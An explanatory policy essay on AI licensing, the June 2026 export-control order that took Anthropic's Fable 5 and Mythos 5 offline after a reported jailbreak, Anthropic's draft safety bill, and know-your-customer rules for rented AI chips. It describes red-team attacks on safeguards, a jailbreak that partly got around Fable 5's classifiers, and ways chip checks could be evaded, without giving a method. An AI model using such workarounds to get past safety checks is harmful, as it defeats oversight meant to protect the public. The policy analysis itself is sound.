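Licensing puts more immediate pressure on a company than liability does, because the company needs an official's permission now, while a lawsuit is something it might lose in five years. The United States has no general licensing system for AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic took both offline worldwide.

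### Approval in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses "approval regulation" to mean rules that require a company to show that a product is safe before selling it. The paper takes three American agencies as models. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, and the manufacturer then needs a further approval to build copies of that design. A drug company must complete laboratory studies and human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results, and safety monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, and requires features that prevent accidents.

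In each industry the company carries the burden of proof, so missing evidence keeps the product off the market, whereas in the chatbot lawsuits it usually helps the company. The agencies also get several chances to object, including after a product is in use, when problems that testing missed may appear.

Mark and Scher suggest that an AI regulator could require approval before a developer trains a model, publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), or sells access to it over the internet.

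The idea of licensing AI models drew wide attention in 2023. That May, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, set out what such licences might cover. It argued that they might become justified later, if models began to pose severe threats to public safety.

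A licence to deploy a model would most closely match the rules in other dangerous industries. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that it would be enough, because a dangerous model could leak or be stolen before its developer applied for one. They suggested adding a licence to develop models. To get one, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run.

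### Objections to licensing AI

A licence needs a test that applicants can pass or fail. Drug trials compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. Nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose model. People can use it in ways its developer never considered, and some deliberately attack its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

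An inaccurate test would also block many safe models. In a hypothetical example, 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. On average it would block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so about 84% of the blocked models would be safe. That might be worth it if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people. But most of the rejected developers would have a legitimate complaint, and a regulator whose rejections are usually wrong will struggle to keep its political support.

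Another objection is that licensing entrenches the companies that already lead the market. The cost of an application is a much greater burden for a start-up than for a company with billions in revenue. When the head of a leading company asks for licences, as Altman did, critics suspect him of seeking this advantage. A government can exempt small developers, but the exemption would also cover a small developer with a dangerous model. It is hard to judge how serious the problem would be, because no American developer has yet worked under a standing licensing system.

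The First Amendment also limits licensing, because courts are suspicious of prior restraints, rules that block speech or publication in advance. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement that he obtain an arms-export licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be protected speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and the question remains unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a release licence that gave developers fair procedures. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

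They consider administrative law the larger obstacle to licensing. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance, so a licensing system would need a new statute. The agency would then have to write its rules through procedures that may be too slow to keep up with AI development. A government that wants to act quickly therefore has a reason to look for powers it already has.

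### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration came close to proposing mandatory approval. By early May 2026, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about how quickly attackers might exploit software vulnerabilities. According to National Law Review, officials considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to FDA review.

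Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), citing press reports, attributes the rejection to concerns raised by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that the longer review period then under discussion would slow product releases.

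On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

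The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline to take part in this arrangement, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

The order's opening section gives innovation and American dominance in AI as reasons to avoid burdensome regulation. Together with the reported lobbying over the timetable, this is fairly direct evidence that competitive pressure weakened the legal layer before it was in place. A mandatory review would have delayed all American developers equally, but they could still have lost ground to foreign rivals.

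The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department used such authority ten days later.

### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work.

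Fable 5 was available to the general public, and Anthropic explicitly relied on defense in depth to make it safe. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers to block those the model didn't refuse, and analysed usage for signs of misuse. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak would usually unlock only one of those. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a broad range of dangerous abilities.

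Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials about the capabilities of frontier models in general.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

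The shutdown therefore also affected Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that their software might be sending requests to the models automatically, through coding tools or sales platforms. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued to overturn the order. According to TechSpot, the company said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive.

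In a letter on 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

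By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about any malicious use it found, and to help write standards for later models.

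### What did the jailbreak expose?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the administration's explanation for the order, as given by Sacks. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a reluctant last resort when it refused.

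A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic's response had damaged trust. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Several of its sources said the government had told Anthropic to expect the launch to be the first test of the new executive order.

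Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It says the letter gave no details of the security concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without explaining why, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that day.

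Outsiders' statements mostly support Anthropic on the technical question. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that, by all accounts, the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. Some security professionals had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too strict and blocked routine defensive work. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. However, lawyers at Mayer Brown think that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

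This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both the comparison with other models and the account of CAISI's opinion come from Anthropic, which had a great deal to gain from a mild verdict. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

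Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour and little else. If so, finding one is almost no evidence that a model is more dangerous than its rivals. Suppose testers could find a narrow jailbreak in 99% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones. A regulator who thought a model had a 2% chance of being dangerous should still put the chance at 2% after hearing about the jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the order's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases from every frontier developer.

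But officials may have been more worried about the next jailbreak. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced them that jailbreaks exposing Fable 5's more dangerous abilities were close. Anthropic thought that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A cautious official who believed both could reasonably want the model offline even if the reported jailbreak was minor. However, that is an argument against offering the model to the public at all, and a classifier that blocks one technique does not resolve the concern. The government lifted the controls once the classifier was ready, as if the specific jailbreak had been the problem.

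### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one cited two legal grounds:

- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
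- Under an existing regulation, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user sends a prompt and gets back an answer while the weights stay on the developer's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power.

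Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the government might make, that access might amount to handing over the technology because foreign companies can question a model a vast number of times and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. The rules exclude object code even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

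Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and he thinks this could include a model's answers if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Even then, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, which was disputed.

Legion's lawsuit raised these questions, but Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week after the company sued, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. As with the Garcia settlement, a quick resolution helped the people involved but left the law unclear. The government can still threaten to use the power. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. Developers have to consider that when deciding whether to join the voluntary review, so it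 may be less voluntary than Trump's disclaimer implies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a court fight with another part of the government when the letter arrived. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use. According to Terms.Law's *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (2026), Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label normally applies to companies, such as Huawei, that are tied to foreign adversaries.

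Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, but the two sides kept negotiating. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reproduces a 4 March email, later a court exhibit, in which a senior Pentagon official told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. Hours later Hegseth declared the company a risk, allegedly because of the danger of sabotage and data theft.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging that the government was unlawfully retaliating against it. At a hearing in San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "troubling" and said it did not seem tailored to the government's stated security concern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Calls US Government Ban on Anthropic AI ‘Troubling’* (2026). On 26 March she blocked the administration's ban on government use of Anthropic's technology while the case continued, and the Justice Department appealed.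 In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions. MeriTalk reported in August that the conflict might reach the Supreme Court.

This history gave people reason to be suspicious of the June order. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and said it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

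There is also evidence that the order was not retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic with no obvious wish to see it punished. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the order, and lifted it in less than three weeks. On 26 June another AI developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so officials were worried about more than Anthropic.

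The public record does not settle whether officials sent the order out of concern or out of spite, mainly because it was a private letter that stated no standard. When a regulator grounds an aircraft model, by contrast, it normally publishes its reasons, and engineers elsewhere can check them.

Doubts about motive could weaken the technical layer as well. Safety researchers depend on companies to share jailbreaks with one another and with governments. A company that believes officials might use such a report against it has a reason to share less. A rival could also use a report to get a competitor's product withdrawn. Nobody has shown that this happened in June. Anthropic promised afterwards to report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly, though it was trying to get its models back online at the time.

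### A fast order and a technical repair

The order came three days after the launch, while the first ruling in Garcia's case came 15 months after her son's death, and judges rarely move faster than that. BIS moved quickly by skipping most of the steps that make regulation slow. Kessler said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review because none was required. An ordinary export licence application, by contrast, goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

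Skipping those steps drew criticism from Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, who objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

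The order was also much broader than its purpose required. Officials wanted to keep dangerous abilities away from foreign intelligence services, but hospitals, lawyers and programmers in America also lost the model. Anthropic could have complied more narrowly if it had been able to identify its customers reliably. The ban on access for foreign staff might also have delayed the repair, since Rozenshtein notes that it could exclude some of the researchers needed for it. Vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports reviewable AI oversight, argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all.

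If the administration was right about the danger, that verdict is too harsh. Taking a model offline while engineers repair its safeguards is what a backup layer should do, and no classifier could have done it. The order was hard to evade because both models ran on computers that Anthropic or its American cloud partners controlled. It would have achieved little if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights. It also could not restrict Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that, according to Anthropic's tests, could reproduce the disputed findings.

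The repair was technical. Once the new classifier was in place and Commerce had lifted the controls, Anthropic's training, classifiers and monitoring were again users' main protection. The government gained some information and a promise of earlier access to future models, which may help it catch the next problem.

A formal licence before release might not have changed much. American and British government testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards, and according to Anthropic the results were better than for any earlier model. A regulator relying on those results would probably have approved it. The licensing process would then have missed the same attacks as the classifiers, because both depended on what the same testers thought to try. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak only after the launch, so a licensing system for AI would need something like the FDA's monitoring of drugs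 already on sale, with a clear rule for suspending approval.

The order also imposed the safety tax on a single company, whereas a general licensing rule would spread it across all developers. Anthropic's customers could switch to rival models that, if Anthropic's tests were right, posed the same risk. The government had a competitive reason to settle quickly, since a long ban on a leading model might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. It is impossible to tell whether that shortened the ban or whether the ban ended because the classifier was ready.

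### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop dangerous models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on 12 June, the company said the power should be part of a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

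In October Anthropic began circulating a draft of that statute in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill turns a policy framework the company published in June into legal text. The framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under the bill, developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer, and would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of the kinds the bill covers.

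Even then, Commerce could not stop the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

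The four arrangements differ most in what happens while the question of safety is still open.

| Arrangement | Who decides? | What has to be shown? | Can the public use the product in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of a drug | The FDA | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | No |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The developer | Nothing | If the developer chooses |
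| The letter of 12 June | The Commerce Department | No published standard | No, in practice |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | The government must show an imminent risk above the threshold | Yes, until the judge orders a halt |

Under the draft, a developer could release a model without permission and the government would carry the burden of proof, so it isn't a licensing bill in the sense Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. This protects companies from arbitrary orders and avoids most of the constitutional difficulty over prior restraints. But it loses much of licensing's advantage over liability, which is that someone has to establish safety before the public bears the risk.

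It would probably have prevented the June shutdown. By Anthropic's account, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that other models could also find, and these would have caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. If Sacks was right about a working cyber weapon, Commerce might have won, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, so a hearing need not have taken much longer than the letter did. The requirement that the danger be imminent is harder to meet. An official may have good reason to think that somebody will soon find a universal jailbreak, but be unable to say when, or what damage it would do.

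The draft bill raises an obvious concern about regulatory capture, because Anthropic wrote the test for when the government may stop it, and set the threshold high. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* records both criticisms. Under the bill, developers could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments.

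Giving the decision to a judge provides some protection against capture and against a government that wants to punish a critic. But a judge could act only after Commerce brought a case, and Commerce is also responsible for promoting American industry. If officials feared slowing the country's leading developers, they might never bring one.

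## Know-your-customer checks: Chinese access to rented AI chips

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require suppliers to collect that kind of information in advance. American officials have tried for years to write such a rule for computing power. Chinese companies need a licence to buy the most advanced American AI chips, but until recently they appeared free to rent time on them in data centres outside China.

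Know-your-customer checks address the risk of someone training a dangerous model of their own, which safeguards on an American model, such as Anthropic's classifiers, can't prevent. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the owners of those chips can refuse to rent them out.

### A banking rule for computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government make computing providers check their biggest customers, much as banks do. Most of these providers are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out chips in their own data centres. A provider would establish a customer's identity, owners and general purpose, and keep a record of the large requests it accepted and refused.

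The provider would report any customer that fitted a high-risk profile to the Commerce Department. Warning signs might include unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models then needed. Another would be appearing on the Entity List, Commerce's blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to obtain American goods. The government could order the provider to cut off a customer.

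Only very large customers would face these checks. Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at the total number of arithmetic operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. A handful of models would have met this threshold at the time. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate a customer's total without looking at its code or data. They might set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without having passed the checks.

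Renting out chips is easier to control than selling them, because a cloud company can end a rental at any time, while a seller can't take back an exported chip or decide how the buyer uses it. Partly for this reason, Egan and Heim preferred targeted checks to a complete ban on Chinese customers.

A developer could get round the checks by spreading one training project over several cloud companies, much as some American bank customers split up large sums to avoid the reports that banks must file on transactions above $10,000 in a day. It could also rent through shell companies that hide its owners. The providers might catch this by sharing information, but competition law could restrict this sharing.

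Enforcement may also come late. Regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low until they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Egan and Heim expected cloud companies to know much more than the officials overseeing them, which creates a risk of regulatory capture. They also warned that customers could move to countries with weaker rules if only the United States adopted the scheme.

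### Three attempts before 2026

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened the limits it had set a year earlier on selling advanced chips to China. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gave China's military modernisation as the reason.

The new rule also covered chips sent to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not expressly cover a Chinese company that only rented time on a chip in, say, Malaysia (National Law Review, 2026). Companies had reason to think renting was allowed, because BIS had issued opinions that cloud services fell outside its rules. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled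 onward, but Chinese companies could get much of the same benefit by renting, apparently without breaking the law.

A second attempt was to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Trump ordered Commerce to require this in January 2021, in the last days of his first term, mainly as a defence against hackers. Commerce published a draft rule three years later, in January 2024. The draft would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office a year later and revoked the Biden order on AI that had called for the reports.

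The third attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in the Biden administration's final week. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could obtain chips fairly freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely barred, and buyers everywhere else needed a licence, an approved status or an exemption. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

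At the same time, BIS issued guidance warning that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies could break the law if the supplier knew the models would help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Mondaq article interprets this as a reason for suppliers to ask more questions, not as a ban on such training.

For the next 18 months there was no clear rule against renting the chips. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres during the gap in the controls, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

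### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while the agency collects comments. BIS described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

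Suppose a data centre operator in Japan wants to buy several thousand Nvidia chips and rent some of them to a Chinese AI developer. The seller must first work out how much computing power Chinese companies will get. BIS measures this in units of total processing performance (TPP), which combine a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. The seller needs a licence if it knows that companies based in China, Macau or more than 20 other countries will have access to over 12 million units. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023, counts for 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 223 of the newer B300s.

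Splitting the chips among several buildings doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share computing resources or workloads, even if they are connected only digitally.

The seller must also get information about the data centre's own customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, and keep records it can show to BIS. A subsidiary in Singapore, for example, counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

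If the data centre refuses to provide this information or doesn't have it, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt before shipping. This is probably the most important part of the rule, since a seller could otherwise protect itself by not asking.

The duty continues after delivery. If the data centre starts renting to a Chinese developer two years later and passes the limit, it needs a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The seller has to warn it of this in advance.

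BIS now also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use the chips, because it considers smuggling through these countries more likely. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports of what it shipped and to whom.

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as a shopping site's suggestions, but Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to require a licence for those too after the 90 days.

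### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States because chips installed there have never been exported, according to National Law Review. Under the new rule, a seller has to investigate a Chinese company that rents chips in Japan, but not one that rents the same chips in Virginia. The unfinished 2024 rule would have covered American cloud companies.

BIS also claims that some renting has been illegal since 2023. In its view, the words "for an entity" already covered a data centre in which a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It is encouraging companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Given BIS's earlier advice, many will be surprised to learn that they broke it.

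WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for everything in the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January but which had not become law. A data centre that challenged the rule in court could cite both that support and the earlier advice.

### How much can 750 chips compute?

The limit looks very low beside the clusters that train frontier models. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, so 12 million units is equivalent to

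12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

which is about what 758 H100s can do at full speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

California and New York apply their frontier AI laws to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is 43 times as many operations, and these chips would need more than ten years to reach it. Outside researchers usually estimate that GPT-4, which Egan and Heim used as their starting point, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The same chips would need roughly two years for that.

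But a model doesn't have to be that large to matter. V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, would have fallen below a limit near 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reported that training it took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At that rate, 758 chips could train a similar model in about five months.

The new BIS rule also differs from Egan and Heim's scheme in that it counts how much computing power customers can use at once, rather than a customer's total operations over time. A chip seller can apply BIS's measure more easily, because it knows how many chips it is shipping but not how long anyone will use them. But the measure also catches companies that rent chips for ordinary services, such as running a chatbot, and never train a model.

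A Chinese developer could still split a project by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. If it connected the chips to train a single model, BIS could argue that the sites were linked, but each company would see only a customer below the limit. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to address this situation, but the descriptions of the new rule by National Law Review, WilmerHale and Katten mention no such system.

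### Megaspeed

A company that lies about its customers or smuggles chips out of its data centre poses a harder problem. Commerce has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspicions that it passed restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. The Commerce and Justice departments described the investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, and Commerce blacklisted the company six days later.

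| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American agents and Singapore police inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation |
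| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List |

Officials have not shown publicly that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the joint statement announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive. The statement cited six other investigations, in which prosecutors had charged 17 people over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars.

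Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government restricted the company. A private refusal to sell is much weaker than a place on the Entity List, because other suppliers don't have to follow it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's decision. His claim appears in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), published by the conservative opinion site RedState, and the joint statement does not address it.

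Accounts conflict on why the Justice Department took over the case. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had been investigating for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case moved to Justice in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The order of events is suspicious, but Justice prosecutes federal crimes, so it would have taken over a serious smuggling case eventually. Commerce could also still add Megaspeed to the Entity List during the criminal investigation, and it eventually did.

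Publicity probably hastened that decision. On 29 October the *Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed Megaspeed's former chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China calls the accusation groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had not blacklisted the company, and Commerce blacklisted it ten days later.

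Part of the delay could have come from a general freeze on new listings instead of Nvidia's influence. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025 and had also held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT. A general freeze would have protected Megaspeed even if Nvidia had never called anyone, but it can't explain why Commerce took no action between opening the investigation in 2024 and the start of the freeze.

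McGuire argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because Commerce left out a designation that extends the blacklist to goods made abroad, and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed would have needed a licence anyway under the new rule for Singapore, but officials will now refuse it by default.

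### What would a customer check have found?

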